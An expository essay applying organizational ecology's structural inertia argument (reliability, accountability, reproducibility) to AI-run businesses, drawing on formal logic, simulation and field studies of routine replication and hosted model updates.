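# Whether AI-Run Operations Would Meet the Reliability and Reproducibility That Organizational Selection Rewards

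## The claim that selection favors reliable and accountable organizations

Organizational ecology is a branch of sociology that studies populations of organizations, such as all the airlines, newspapers or day care centers in a region, to explain why some kinds survive and others disappear. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*, published in the *American Sociological Review* in 1984, two of the field's founders, Michael Hannan and John Freeman, argued that modern societies favor organizations that perform reliably, can account for what they did, and keep nearly the same structure from one day to the next. They had human organizations in mind, but companies have since begun to hand work to AI systems that act with little or no human decision-making. By Hannan and Freeman's argument, selection should favor AI-run operations if they have these properties to a greater degree than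 the human organizations they would replace, and work against them if they have them to a lesser degree.

Selection here means that some organizations fail or lose support while others survive, so that over the years the organizations that remain differ on average from those that started. This can happen without anyone deliberately choosing which survive, as clients take their business elsewhere, investors decline to put in more money, and employees leave.

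### Reliability as low variance

Hannan and Freeman proposed that organizations succeed because they are reliable, whereas a familiar explanation is that they produce more cheaply than looser arrangements of people could. Potential members, investors and clients face uncertainty, and they may care less about getting the lowest price than about being certain that a product of some minimum quality will be available when they need it. They may rationally pay a good deal for that certainty. For example, a patient who needs one operation can have a bad outcome even at a hospital with good average results.

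Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, illustrate the preference with Eastern Airlines' shuttle service, which guaranteed every passenger a seat and kept aircraft in reserve. On June 12, 1961, Eastern flew an extra aircraft for one passenger who did not fit on the scheduled flight. The flight lost money, but the publicity more than made up for it. Eastern thus profited from a guarantee that made no sense on cost per seat alone, though we cannot infer from one well-publicized flight how much certainty customers will buy, or at what price.

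Hannan and Freeman defined reliability by the variance of performance, including its timing, rather than by its average level. Suppose one supplier takes three days on average but sometimes delivers the next day and sometimes after two weeks, while another always takes five days. The second supplier is slower on average but more reliable, and a factory that has to plan its production may well prefer it.

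They applied the definition in two ways, both times comparing organizations with ad hoc producers, meaning people who come together for a single job. Across producers, an outcome drawn at random from a population of organizations should vary less than one drawn at random from ad hoc groups. Over time, a given organization's output should vary less than that of an ad hoc producer. The standard decomposition of variance, which Hannan and Freeman did not write out, connects the two. If Y is the quality of one delivery and P the producer that made it, then

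Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | P)] + Var(E[Y | P]).

The first term on the right is how much a typical producer varies from one delivery to the next. The second is how much producers' averages differ. A client who picks a producer blindly faces both kinds of variation, while a client who stays with one producer faces only the variation between that producer's deliveries.

This definition is in some tension with the reason they gave for it. A producer whose work is uniformly poor has low variance and so counts as reliable, yet it fails the client who wanted a minimum quality. The fairest reading seems to be that the argument assumes performance meets some minimum, and that above this minimum consistency may matter more than a higher average.

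### Accountability, and accounts that need not be true

The other advantage that Hannan and Freeman claimed for organizations is accountability. An accountable organization can document how it used its resources and reconstruct the sequence of decisions, rules and actions that led to a particular outcome. They traced the demand for accountability to the spread of norms of rationality in modern life, a theme they took from Max Weber. Organizations such as banks, government agencies and large customers prefer to deal with others that show signs of orderly procedure. As an example, they linked the rise of public accountancy in the United States to British investors in American railroads who wanted assurance that their money was being managed properly.

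For Hannan and Freeman, accountability requires an internally consistent argument that suitable rules and procedures existed and that they would produce sensible allocations and actions. The organization does not have to tell the truth about how it spent its resources or how a debacle came about. Kelly and Amburgey give the example of medical care, where the patient's full recovery may matter less than whether the provider can show that licensed doctors followed accepted treatment. The standard therefore concerns procedure more than results, and an organization can meet it with a consistent account that is partly false. Anyone who requires true explanations from AI is setting a higher standard than Hannan and Freeman thought selection imposed on human organizations.

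They expected the pressure for accountability to be strongest under four conditions:

- the organization makes symbolic or information-heavy products, such as education or branded goods, as opposed to something like undifferentiated wheat;
- its work carries substantial risk, as medical care does;
- it typically has long-term relations with its employees or clients;
- its purposes are highly political.

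Much of the work that companies now give to language models, such as advice, reports and replies to customers, meets the first condition, and some also meets the second. If Hannan and Freeman were right, AI is entering many of the fields where people most strongly demand that organizations account for their actions.

### From reproducible structure to inertia

Hannan and Freeman argued that an organization can be reliable and accountable only if its structure is very nearly the same today as it was yesterday, with the same roles, lines of authority and channels of communication. They called this reproducibility. In principle, the members could meet every morning and decide to recreate yesterday's arrangements, but this is unlikely to work for long. Hannan and Freeman named two more dependable sources of reproducibility.

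One is institutionalization, in which people come to take the organization's purposes and lines of authority for granted and stop arguing about them. This makes collective action much easier. It also makes change harder, because members come to value the organization for its own sake, and a proposal to redesign it becomes a moral and political quarrel when it might have been a technical question.

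The other source is the standardized routine, an idea that Hannan and Freeman took from *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. A routine is a pattern of activity that an organization can repeat without redesigning it. Nelson and Winter held that organizations "remember by doing", meaning that they keep most of their working knowledge by using it and only part of it is in files. In a crane crew, for example, a worker on the ground sees that the load must come down slightly and gives a hand signal, and the operator reads it and lowers the hook. Neither person's knowledge is useful without the other's. The organization's memory is the link between the two, which they built up through shared experience, and a manual that described each job separately would leave it out.

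A routine does not have to produce the same output every time. *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (Becker, Lazaric, Nelson and Winter, 2005) gives the example of a restaurant kitchen that cooks a different mix of dishes every evening, depending on what customers order. Few people would say that the restaurant has changed, because variation in response to the input is part of routine operation. Under Hannan and Freeman's argument, variation counts against an organization only when a client cannot trace it to anything in the order.

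With these pieces in place the formal argument is short. In plain words:

- Assumption 1. In modern societies, selection favors kinds of organization that perform with high reliability and have a high level of accountability.
- Assumption 2. Reliability and accountability require a highly reproducible structure.
- Assumption 3. A highly reproducible structure generates strong pressure against change.
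- Theorem 1. Selection in modern societies therefore favors organizations whose structures have high inertia.

If reliability and accountability help organizations survive, and both require a reproducible structure, then organizations without such a structure drop out faster and the survivors are more reproducible as a group. What makes them reproducible also makes them resist change, so the surviving population is more inert than the original one. Clients and investors never wanted this inertia, but it accompanied something they did want. Hannan and Freeman stressed that, in their account, inertia is a result of selection, not a condition for it. The process requires only reasonably strong selection and a starting population in which some organizations are already highly reproducible.

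A structure has high inertia here when the organization reorganizes much more slowly than its environment changes, so the same firm could be inert in a fast-moving industry but not in a slow-moving one. The claim also concerns what Hannan and Freeman called core features: stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and, broadly, marketing strategy. They expected attempts to change these to disrupt performance, at least temporarily, and so raise the risk of failure.

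Other researchers have since questioned the logic and the facts. Kelly and Amburgey, for instance, found no link between change and failure among American airlines from 1962 to 1985. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) recast the theorem as a claim about the median level of inertia in a closed population.

### AI agents, autonomous operation and human review

Applying the argument to AI requires specifying what kind of system would do the work. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the term "agent" has no standard definition and that leading developers emphasize different things. OpenAI speaks of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes a language model directing its own steps and tool use. This section uses "AI agent" for what these definitions share, a language model connected to tools, such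 as a web browser, a payment system or a company database, that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for larger systems, usually several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it over long periods with minimal supervision. An AI-run business would often be a system of this larger kind.

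How much such a system does alone is separate from how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which the developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a design decision. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. The paper distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The distinction that matters for selection is between the last two. An approver signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck, while an observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

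Autonomous operation is work in which AI output takes effect without a person approving it first. Human review is any arrangement in which a person checks the output, or can override it, before it takes effect. An off-switch alone is not review, because the agent has usually acted by the time someone presses it. Many real arrangements mix the two. When a person acts as approver, the agent makes small decisions alone and submits only the large ones, so most of its actions are autonomous even though the company can truthfully say that a person is in charge. Feng and colleagues also warn that an approver who has stopped paying attention may rubber-stamp everything. Such review may satisfy a demand for accountability but do little for reliability.

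Two firms with the same model can choose to give it different amounts of autonomy, so selection can act on that difference. Whether selection would favor the firm that removed the human approver depends on whether the AI's performance varies little, whether someone can reconstruct its decisions, and whether the firm can reproduce the structure that does the work.

A high average score is little evidence of low variance. Suppose two systems each cost their owner an average of ten cents a task in mistakes. One makes a one-dollar mistake in every tenth task, and the other makes a hundred-dollar mistake in every thousandth. The variance of the cost is about 0.09 squared dollars for the first system and about 10 for the second. AI may also affect the two terms of the decomposition differently. Firms that all run on the same model might resemble one another closely, which would reduce the differences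 between producers, while each firm's own results still vary from run to run. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that nominally distinct agents may share an underlying model and its systematic errors, so a client who changes supplier after a failure may meet the same failure again.

Software can log every action an AI agent takes, but reconstructing the agent's decisions also requires an account of why it took those actions. Nelson and Winter noted in 1982 that a complex machine may embody something like tacit knowledge, in that it gets the job done and nobody can explain how. They said much the same of human organizations. Nobody in a smoothly running organization needs to be able to describe the whole procedure, and a complete description cannot exist because much of the knowledge is tacit. Human organizations are therefore not fully transparent either, but they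 have someone who can answer for the outcome. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* argues that an agent cannot fill that role if its owner can copy, replace or reconfigure it, and that accountability must rest on an identifiable human or organizational operator, backed by records of what the agent did and which model it ran on.

AI differs most from the organizations that Hannan and Freeman described in its reproducibility. Human routines drift, and Becker and colleagues insist that a routine consists of what people actually do, not what managers want done. They quote Nelson and Winter's remark that routine operation is compatible with "laxity, slippage, rule-breaking, defiance, and even sabotage". A model, by contrast, keeps its abilities when it goes unused, and a firm can install an exact copy at a second site. It is less clear whether copying the model also copies a routine. *The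 Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the recorded steps of AI agents form recurring patterns that coordinate work much as routines do, but without the memory and on-the-spot repair that people use to keep a routine going when something unexpected happens.

Assumption 3 may not carry over either. Human organizations resist change because their members defend arrangements they value or benefit from, and software has no such members. A firm could have a highly reproducible operation and replace its core technology overnight, which would break the link between reproducibility and inertia. The replacement would still be risky, because a new model may behave in ways nobody has seen yet, even with the same prompts and tools. By Hannan and Freeman's reasoning, every change to the core puts reliability at risk.

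## Formal and simulation studies of whether selection rewards reliability

Hannan and Freeman assumed that selection favors reliable and accountable organizations, and defended this assumption only with a verbal argument. Studies of real industries have not settled whether they were right. Kelly and Amburgey found no link between change and failure among airlines, and Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, describe the results of many such studies as mixed. The question is hard to settle partly because researchers often use an organization's age and size as a proxy for how elaborate its structure is, but older and larger organizations usually also have more resources, which protect them. Other researchers have examined the argument itself by translating it into formal logic or by simulating populations of firms.

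### The argument in first-order logic

*A Logical Approach to Formalizing Organizational Ecology* (Péli, Bruggeman and colleagues, 1994) translated the theory of inertia into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations. A computer can check whether a conclusion stated in this language follows from its premises. *A Logical Approach to Computational Theory Building* (Kamps, 2000) sets out the 1994 paper's formulas and reports its main finding, that Theorem 1, which says selection favors organizations with high inertia, does not follow from the assumptions as Hannan and Freeman argued it.

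The gap becomes visible if we write each assumption as a comparison between two organizations:

- The more reliable and accountable organization has the better chance of survival.
- The more reliable and accountable organization has the more reproducible structure.
- The organization with the more reproducible structure has more inertia.

According to the theorem, the organization with more inertia has the better chance of survival. But none of its assumptions lets us infer anything about an organization from its inertia. For example, a licensing office may have kept the same structure for thirty years and still take three days to issue one license and three months to issue the next. This office is inert but unreliable, and the assumptions give no reason to expect it to survive.

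Péli and colleagues closed the gap by adding the converse of the second and third assumptions, so that more inertia brings a more reproducible structure, and a more reproducible structure brings more reliability and accountability. The proof then runs from inertia to reproducibility, then to reliability, and finally to survival. The drawback is that inertia, reproducibility and reliability always rise and fall together, at least in organizations that are not reorganizing. Kamps points out that Hannan and Freeman did not intend this. They had treated a reproducible structure as necessary for reliability, but the repaired theory also makes it sufficient.

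A firm that installs exact copies of an AI model at every site may have a more reproducible structure than any human organization, but the original assumptions imply nothing about how much its output varies. Inferring consistent output from reproducible structure requires the added assumption, and an AI model that gives different results when it repeats the same task would be a counterexample to that assumption. The formal version also combines reliability and accountability into a single quantity, so it cannot describe a firm that delivers dependably but cannot explain its decisions, which is one of the more plausible outcomes for an AI-run business.

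Kamps then used a computer program to search for further consequences. From seven assumptions and twelve background statements, such as that a reorganization takes time, the program derived seventeen theorems, twelve more than the original article contains. One of them was that an organization cannot shrink unless it reorganizes. In the theory, inertia rises over time in any organization that is not reorganizing, and larger organizations have more inertia, so an organization that shrank without reorganizing would have to gain and lose inertia at once. Since real firms often shrink without reorganizing, Kamps concluded that the theory is less general than it appeared.

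Péli, Pólos and Hannan (2000) replied in *Back to inertia* that the 1994 version misrepresented part of the original argument, and offered two other formalizations that derive the inertia theorem from much weaker premises.

Weaker premises can be enough if the theorem concerns averages in a population rather than every pair of organizations. Suppose there are 50 inert organizations, of which 20 are reliable, and 50 flexible ones, none of them reliable. If 90% of reliable organizations survive and 50% of all others do, 33 inert organizations and 25 flexible ones remain. Selection has favored inertia, although most inert organizations were unreliable. But this result assumes that inertia does not itself reduce survival. If the inert, unreliable organizations adapt so badly that only 20% of them survive, 24 inert organizations and 25 flexible ones remain, so selection no longer favors inertia.

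The two formalizations in *Back to inertia* are based on different readings of how inertia accumulates. Modest additions to them give opposite predictions about whether an organization's risk of failure falls or rises with age. Péli, Pólos and Hannan concluded that even a faithful formalization usually involves some implicit theory building. The 1984 text thus supports more than one theory, and a prediction about AI may depend on which one we choose.

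### Inertia as protection against costly change

Hannan and Pólos later rebuilt the theory with the sociologist Glenn Carroll, and the new version's argument no longer depends on reliability. *Cascading Organizational Change* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2003) describes an organization's architecture as a set of official rules about matters such as which units exist, who directs them and how they keep accounts. When one unit changes its rules, units below it may be in violation of the new ones. Their adjustments can put still other units in violation, causing a cascade. General Motors, for instance, adopted a decentralized structure in 1920 and afterwards had to change its product policy, means of coordination and financial policy to fit.

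The danger of a change then depends on two quantities. Viscosity is the time a unit typically takes to conform to a new rule, and intricacy measures how strongly the units' arrangements depend on one another. The expected total time that units spend reorganizing is the product of the two:

expected reorganizing time = viscosity × intricacy.

A unit that is reorganizing misses more opportunities than usual. Missed opportunities slow the growth of the organization's resources, and an organization with fewer resources is more likely to fail. Change is dangerous here because it takes up time and resources, whether or not product quality varies. No step in this chain involves clients preferring a steady supplier to an erratic one.

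Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2003) argue in *The fog of change* that organizations begin changes that hurt them because the people who start a change often cannot see how the organization's units depend on one another, a condition the article calls opacity. These people underestimate how long the reorganization will take and what it will cost, so they make changes they would have avoided with better foresight. The article interprets the 1995 collapse of Barings Bank this way. Selection can then favor inertia because organizations that resist change escape the consequences of such misjudgments. In their 2004 article on the evolution of inertia, Hannan and colleagues derive that this selection is stronger when organizations are more intricate and opaque.

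On this account, an AI-run firm does well if its changes cost little or if it can foresee their cost, and it gains nothing from consistency in itself. Software can adopt a new rule almost at once, which would lower viscosity. But a firm in which dozens of agents pass work to one another may be very intricate, and nobody may know that one agent relies on the exact format of another's output until an update changes that format.

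The new version also changes what counts as a core feature. Hannan and colleagues now regard the original list of goals, authority, technology and marketing strategy as ad hoc. They instead count a change as significant if it sets off a cascade of other changes. Replacing the model that runs a business would be significant if prompts, permissions and checks all had to change with it, and minor if everything else could stay the same.

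Both versions need a population in which some organizations resist change, and AI may weaken one source of that resistance. *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, a 2014 manuscript, proposes a definition for the idea that organizations grow more inert with age, which it says had not been precisely defined. Under this definition, inertia is age-related when the maximum number of architectural features an organization can change in one period falls as the organization gets older. The manuscript attributes this to members who come to take long-standing features for granted and oppose changing them. An AI-run firm has hardly any members to oppose a change, so it could be in more danger than a human-run firm if inertia protects firms from bad changes.

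### A simulation that does not assume the premise

Levinthal and Posen tested whether more reliable firms survive even when no rule rewards reliability. In their computer model, selection acts only on current performance.

Each simulated firm consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, ten in each of two areas, such as research and marketing. The payoff of a choice depends on that choice and seven others, five in the same area and two in the other. The program draws these payoffs at random between 0 and 1, and a firm's performance is their average. There are about a million possible combinations of choices. Because the choices interact, a firm can get stuck at a combination that no single change would improve, even though much better ones exist. Levinthal and Posen placed 200 firms at random points and let them search for 100 periods, with two attempts at improvement per period. They averaged the results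 over 100 runs.

Each firm follows one of four fixed search strategies. The last column of the table gives the error rate under strong selection, which I explain below.

| Strategy | How the firm tries a change | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Puts it into operation untested, and reverses it in the next period if performance fell | 71% |
| Integrated | Evaluates it beforehand for the whole firm, and adopts it only if performance would rise | 65% |
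| Parallel | Two departments each evaluate changes beforehand, but only for their own area | 66% |
| Sequential | As in parallel search, but all effort goes to one area until period 30 | 77% |

At the end of each period, a firm survives with probability

s = (firm's performance / best performance in the population)^Z,

where Z sets the strength of selection. With Z = 2, for example, a firm that performs 90% as well as the leader survives the period with probability 0.81. Levinthal and Posen used a weak regime that removes about half of the firms over 100 periods and a strong one that removes about 95%.

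Without selection, all four strategies led to the same average performance in the long run, about 0.69. Baseline firms kept putting bad changes into operation, so their performance fluctuated. Sequential firms improved quickly at first, but when they started on the second area in period 30, much of what they had learned in the first became obsolete.

These differences affected how well current performance predicted later performance. The correlation between performance in period 15 and in period 100 was about 0.52 for integrated firms, 0.36 for baseline firms and 0.27 for sequential firms. Selection therefore often removed firms that would have done well later. Levinthal and Posen measured this error as the share of survivors that would have been outside the top group of the same size if no firm had been removed. Under strong selection, the error rate was between 65% and 77%, which is better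 than the roughly 95% expected from choosing survivors at random.

Selection based on the past twenty periods as well as the current one made slightly fewer errors among baseline firms but more among the other three kinds, because old results understated the current performance of firms that had been improving steadily. A single round of selection in period 15, which Levinthal and Posen compare to venture capital, produced more errors than continuous selection for every strategy. Investors who decide early which AI-run firms to fund would be in a similar position.

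In the last experiment, firms with different strategies competed in one population. When integrated firms competed with baseline firms under strong selection, they started as half the population and made up 63% of the survivors, and the best performer was an integrated firm nearly 80% of the time. Sequential firms lost to baseline firms. Reliability and survival became correlated even though the selection rule did not include reliability and all the strategies had the same long-run average. This is probably the best formal support for Hannan and Freeman's premise.

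These results call for caution, partly because some of the integrated firms' advantage may come from speed. They improved faster than baseline firms because they wasted no periods on changes that failed. The effect on quality was also small. After strong selection, surviving integrated firms performed 0.0047 better on average than surviving baseline firms, a difference of less than 1%. The experiments do not directly test Levinthal and Posen's suggestion that a steadier strategy could displace one with better long-run performance, because the strategies they compared were equally good in the long run. The environment also never changed, and no new firms entered.

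Reliability in the simulation also differs from Hannan and Freeman's. A firm counts as reliable if its present performance predicts its later performance, even if it keeps rising, which is different from giving a client the same quality in every delivery. The simulation bears most directly on how AI-run firms change. A firm that tests a new model on stored cases before using it resembles the integrated firms, while one that lets an agent experiment on live customers resembles the baseline. A firm that spends a year fitting its procedures to one model and then has to replace it may face something like the sequential firms' setback in period 30.

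The firms that exist at a given time may not show the outcome of selection. Barnett and Levinthal (2017), in *Special Issue Introduction*, note that evolutionary processes leave considerable variation among organizations at any moment, and that this variation need not reflect a steady state.

### Variation behind steady results, and accounts detached from work

An organization can deliver consistent results while varying how it works. Moshe Farjoun argued in a 2010 article that stability and change often enable each other, and that organizations may need variation and experiment to remain reliable. Power grid operators, for example, keep the supply steady by constantly adjusting how much each plant generates, and repeating yesterday's settings exactly would cause blackouts. An AI agent that reaches the same correct result by a different route each time is reliable in Hannan and Freeman's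 sense, but one that rigidly repeats its steps may fail when a supplier changes a web form.

Yi, Knudsen and Becker (2016), in *Inertia in Routines*, call inertia "a hidden source of organizational variation". The model of cascades suggests one way this could happen. If some units adopt a new rule immediately and others lag behind, the organization passes through unplanned mixtures of old and new routines. Some of these may work badly, and some may work better than the plan. So even if the parts of an organization are slow to change, its output may not be steady.

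Accountability has a similar problem. In a 1977 article, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and often keep these structures separate from the actual work. A school may have detailed curricula and certified teachers while hardly anyone inspects what happens in the classroom. The formal structure earns support, and the separation lets people adapt their work to circumstances.

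If Meyer and Rowan are right, an organization can satisfy the demand for accountability with reproducible paperwork, even if its way of working is not reproducible. That would undermine the second assumption of the 1984 argument as far as accountability is concerned. It would also make accountability a weak obstacle to autonomous operation, because a firm could keep policies, approval forms and complete logs while its agents made decisions for reasons that appear in none of them. This works only while outsiders accept the documents without examining the work, and they are more likely to examine it after an expensive failure.

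### Survival thresholds and contests

Whether low variance helps a firm survive depends on how good the firm has to be. Suppose that a firm fails in any period in which its performance falls below a threshold T, and that its performance follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its probability of failing in a period is

Φ((T − μ)/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. Let firm A have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Firm B is better on average but less consistent, with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 20.

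| Threshold T | A fails in | B fails in |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.3% of periods | 6.7% of periods |
| 90 | 16% of periods | 16% of periods |
| 105 | 69% of periods | 40% of periods |

With the threshold at 80, A is safer although B is better on average. The difference grows with time. A survives ten independent periods with probability 0.79, and B with probability 0.50. B would need a mean of 120 to be as safe as A. At a threshold of 90, the two firms are equally safe. At 105, B is safer because its higher average and wider swings put it above the threshold more often, while A consistently performs at too low a level.

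Low variance therefore protects a firm that usually performs comfortably above what clients demand, while a firm that usually performs below that threshold can exceed it only through variation. Levinthal and Posen make the related point that weak firms may prefer an erratic strategy because the swings hide how poor their prospects are.

Contests that reward only the best favor variance more strongly. In a 1991 article on exploration (searching for new possibilities) and exploitation (refining what an organization already does), James March found that variability helps a competitor that needs to finish near the top and hurts one that needs to avoid finishing near the bottom. Suppose ten firms have the same mean performance of 100, but nine have a standard deviation of 10 and the tenth has one of 20. The tenth firm comes first about 24% of the time and last about 24% of the time, compared with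 an equal share of 10% for each. This erratic firm is better off than the others if first place brings a large contract and last place is no worse than fifth, but worse off if last place means bankruptcy.

Selection should therefore favor low variance in work such as payroll, claims handling or parts supply, where most competent firms meet the standard, clients return many times, and one bad failure can end the relationship. Low variance should matter much less, or even be a disadvantage, in work such as drug discovery or songwriting, where most attempts fail at little cost and one success pays for the rest. An AI system with a high average and large variation could do well in the second kind of work and badly in the first, even if it were equally able in both.

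Two firms can also have the same mean and variance but very different risks, which the bell curve does not capture. Consider a firm C that performs at exactly 101 in 99 periods out of 100 and at zero in the remaining one. Its mean and standard deviation are almost the same as A's, at about 100 and 10. With a threshold of 80, C fails in 1% of periods and is safer than A. If a more lenient client sets the threshold at 50, A practically never fails, while C still fails in 1% of periods. For AI systems that make severe errors, we therefore need to know how often the worst outcomes occur as well as how much the results vary.

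## Field studies of copying routines, and what AI changes

Hannan and Freeman's reproducibility is about whether one organization can repeat its work from day to day. Field researchers have mostly studied a related problem, the copying of a routine from one site to another, where they can compare the copy with an original that still exists. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, reported that of two comparable units in the same company, one often performed twice as well as the other, and in some cases up to ten times as well.

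### Why human routines copy badly

Routines are hard to copy partly because they depend on tacit knowledge, such as the crane crew's understanding of each other's signals, which no manual contains. Another reason is causal ambiguity, meaning nobody can say for certain which features of a practice make it work. A bakery that opens a second shop may copy the recipes and ovens and still sell worse bread, because the first shop's storeroom is humid and nobody there ever thought about it.

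People also depart from the written procedure. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, distinguish the ostensive aspect of a routine, roughly its structure or general idea, from its performative aspect, the specific actions of specific people at particular times and places. A firm's hiring handbook may list an application, two interviews and a decision, while in practice the department head always phones a former colleague first. If those calls produce the good hires, a new branch that follows the handbook will make worse hires. The original routine may also change while someone is copying it. Feldman (2000), in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, describes routines that participants altered in response to the results of earlier rounds.

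Szulanski surveyed eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox, the European subsidiary of Xerox, to test which obstacles matter most. The companies selected 122 transfers of 38 practices, looking for transfers that had run into difficulty and leaving out anything that one person could do alone. Szulanski sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit receiving it and a third party, and 271 came back. He then estimated how strongly nine possible obstacles correlated with trouble during the transfer.

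Among the barriers to transfer in Szulanski's data, the largest weight (0.53) was for the receiving unit's lack of absorptive capacity, meaning the prior knowledge it needs to recognize and apply something new. Causal ambiguity followed with 0.34, and a distant or laborious relationship between the two units with 0.33. Managers usually blame motivation, such as jealousy between divisions or a dislike of anything "not invented here", but the receiving unit's lack of motivation had a weight of only 0.18, and the source's 0.05. The study shows association only. Because of missing answers, the main analysis used just 87 of the questionnaires, and the companies rarely put forward transfers they had abandoned.

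Contrary to expectation, units that were bad at making new practices routine had less trouble with the transfer. Szulanski suggested that units with well-kept routines had to unlearn them first, which would be a small-scale case of structural inertia.

### Copying from a working example

Winter and Szulanski (2001), in *Replication as Strategy*, studied firms that grow by opening many similar sites. Such a firm first explores until it has a business model that works, then stabilizes the model and copies it on a large scale. Ideally it would copy what Winter and Szulanski call the Arrow core, after the economist Kenneth Arrow. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss, 2009) describes it as the full and correct specification of the features worth replicating and the settings that suit them. Firms can only approximate that specification, so they rely on a template, a working example that people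 can go back to and inspect.

Jensen and Szulanski (2007), in *Template Use and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer*, followed Rank Xerox for eight years as it tried three times to spread practices across 15 western European countries. The first and third attempts succeeded and the second failed, although top management supported all three equally, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Knowledge transfer*. In the second attempt, the company had no working example. Its blueprint combined practices that nobody had tested or used together, according to INSEAD's (2020) profile of Szulanski. Something else about the second attempt may have contributed to its failure, but a general trend at the company would not easily explain a failure between two successes.

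Factories at the chipmaker Intel used to adapt each new manufacturing process, and in one generation of chips it took about a year for a new factory's yield, the share of chips that work, to match the development line's. Intel then adopted a policy called Copy Exactly, which required engineers to reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to the number of bends in a pipe. *How to Replicate Success*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, mentions that Intel even used the same paint on the walls. Szulanski describes a new factory with a door that led nowhere, copied from one that had led to another building. In the next generation, two new factories matched the development line's yield in record time. Intel still says that it transfers new processes identically from a central development factory to its other factories.

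The policy also prohibited engineers from correcting a measurement that was off at the new factory by adjusting another setting, because that might upset something nobody measured. They had to find the cause. When a subtle fault appeared in the chips' metal lines, they only had to check the known exceptions and look for copying errors, and within a week they traced it to a typing error in a process recipe. Intel's overall yield rose from roughly 50% in 1985 to more than 80% in 1992, but copying explains only part of the increase, because in those years the company also automated its factories, closed the worst ones and removed sources of contamination.

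The most direct evidence on selection comes from a franchise chain that sold photocopying, office supplies and business services. *Reproducing knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, 2007) tracked the chain's American outlets from 1991 to 2001. The franchisor recommended 12 products and the share of revenue each should bring in, from 36% for the first to 2% for the last. Of nearly 2,500 outlets that opened during the study, 111 closed. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, an outlet that differed from the recommended mix by one standard deviation was twice as likely to fail, after controlling for size, past growth and local competition.

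This is what we would expect from Hannan and Freeman's argument. But a struggling outlet may try unusual products out of desperation, and controlling for past growth only partly rules this out. The researchers also had no data on profits. And the franchisor recommended a mix that had already worked at many sites, so we can learn little from the result about faithful copies of an unproven original. Local knowledge is also still useful when an outlet has a template. Megan Lawrence's research, described in Vanderbilt University's *Learning by doing* (2021), suggests that templates work together with learning on site.

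### Which parts of an AI routine copy exactly

Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) list many scholars who compared organizational routines to computer programs. AI makes the comparison almost literal, but only for some parts of a routine. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to handle refund requests for an online shop and wants to install the agent at a second shop.

| Part of the routine | What the firm can copy exactly | What may still differ at the second shop |
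|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers learned in training | The whole file, if the firm has it | The hardware, and the random choices that the software makes as it generates text |
| Instructions | Every character | Their effect, if the shop uses another version of the model |
| Tools | The firm's own code and settings | Outside services, such as payment systems and carriers' websites |
| Data | A snapshot of policies and past orders | Every order that arrives afterwards |
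| Memory, the notes that the agent has saved | All the notes | Their relevance, since they concern the first shop's customers |
| People and outside agents | Nothing | Customers, staff and suppliers, and how they respond |

Even when everything in the middle column is identical, the agent may answer the same request differently on different runs.

When a firm copies an AI agent to a second shop, two of Szulanski's three main obstacles nearly disappear. The copy has the same absorptive capacity as the original because it has the same abilities, and the relationship between the two shops hardly matters because nobody has to teach anyone. The third obstacle, causal ambiguity, remains. The agent may calm angry customers because of a sentence in its instructions, a note in its memory, or a patient warehouse clerk who answers its questions quickly. A firm that copied everything would not need to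 know which, but this firm does because the clerk stays at the first shop.

The firm can look for the cause more easily than Intel could. It can run the agent repeatedly on the same thousand stored requests, removing one sentence or one note each time. But no one replies to the agent in these runs, so the test leaves out the people whom the firm could not copy.

### Updates and withdrawals of hosted models

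Many firms don't have the model's weights and instead send requests to the provider's computers, often using a general name that points to whichever version is current. When the provider updates that version, a firm's routine can change overnight without anyone at the firm changing anything.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A human reader would have ignored the marks, but software that passed the answers directly to another program would have stopped working.

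Providers also offer fixed versions, which protect a firm from such surprises until the provider retires them. The firm then has to move to another model, using instructions its staff tuned to the old one. Intel required its equipment suppliers to introduce improvements on its development line first, so that it could test them before they reached production. Few customers of an AI provider could demand that. They can test a new version before they switch, but the provider sets the deadline for switching.

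A firm can avoid this dependence by running a model with downloadable weights on its own machines. It can keep that model unchanged for as long as it likes, though it has to maintain the equipment and may have to accept a weaker model.

### Interpreting instructions or running a fixed program

A firm can codify work for AI in two ways. The model can read written instructions and decide each case itself, or it can write an ordinary program that handles every case without the model. If a shop refunds unused items within 30 days, a program will compare the dates the same way every time, even after the provider has retired the model that wrote it. But a simple program cannot tell from a photograph whether someone has worn a jacket, or make a sensible exception for a customer who missed the deadline because of a flood. A model can do both, though it may treat similar customers differently.

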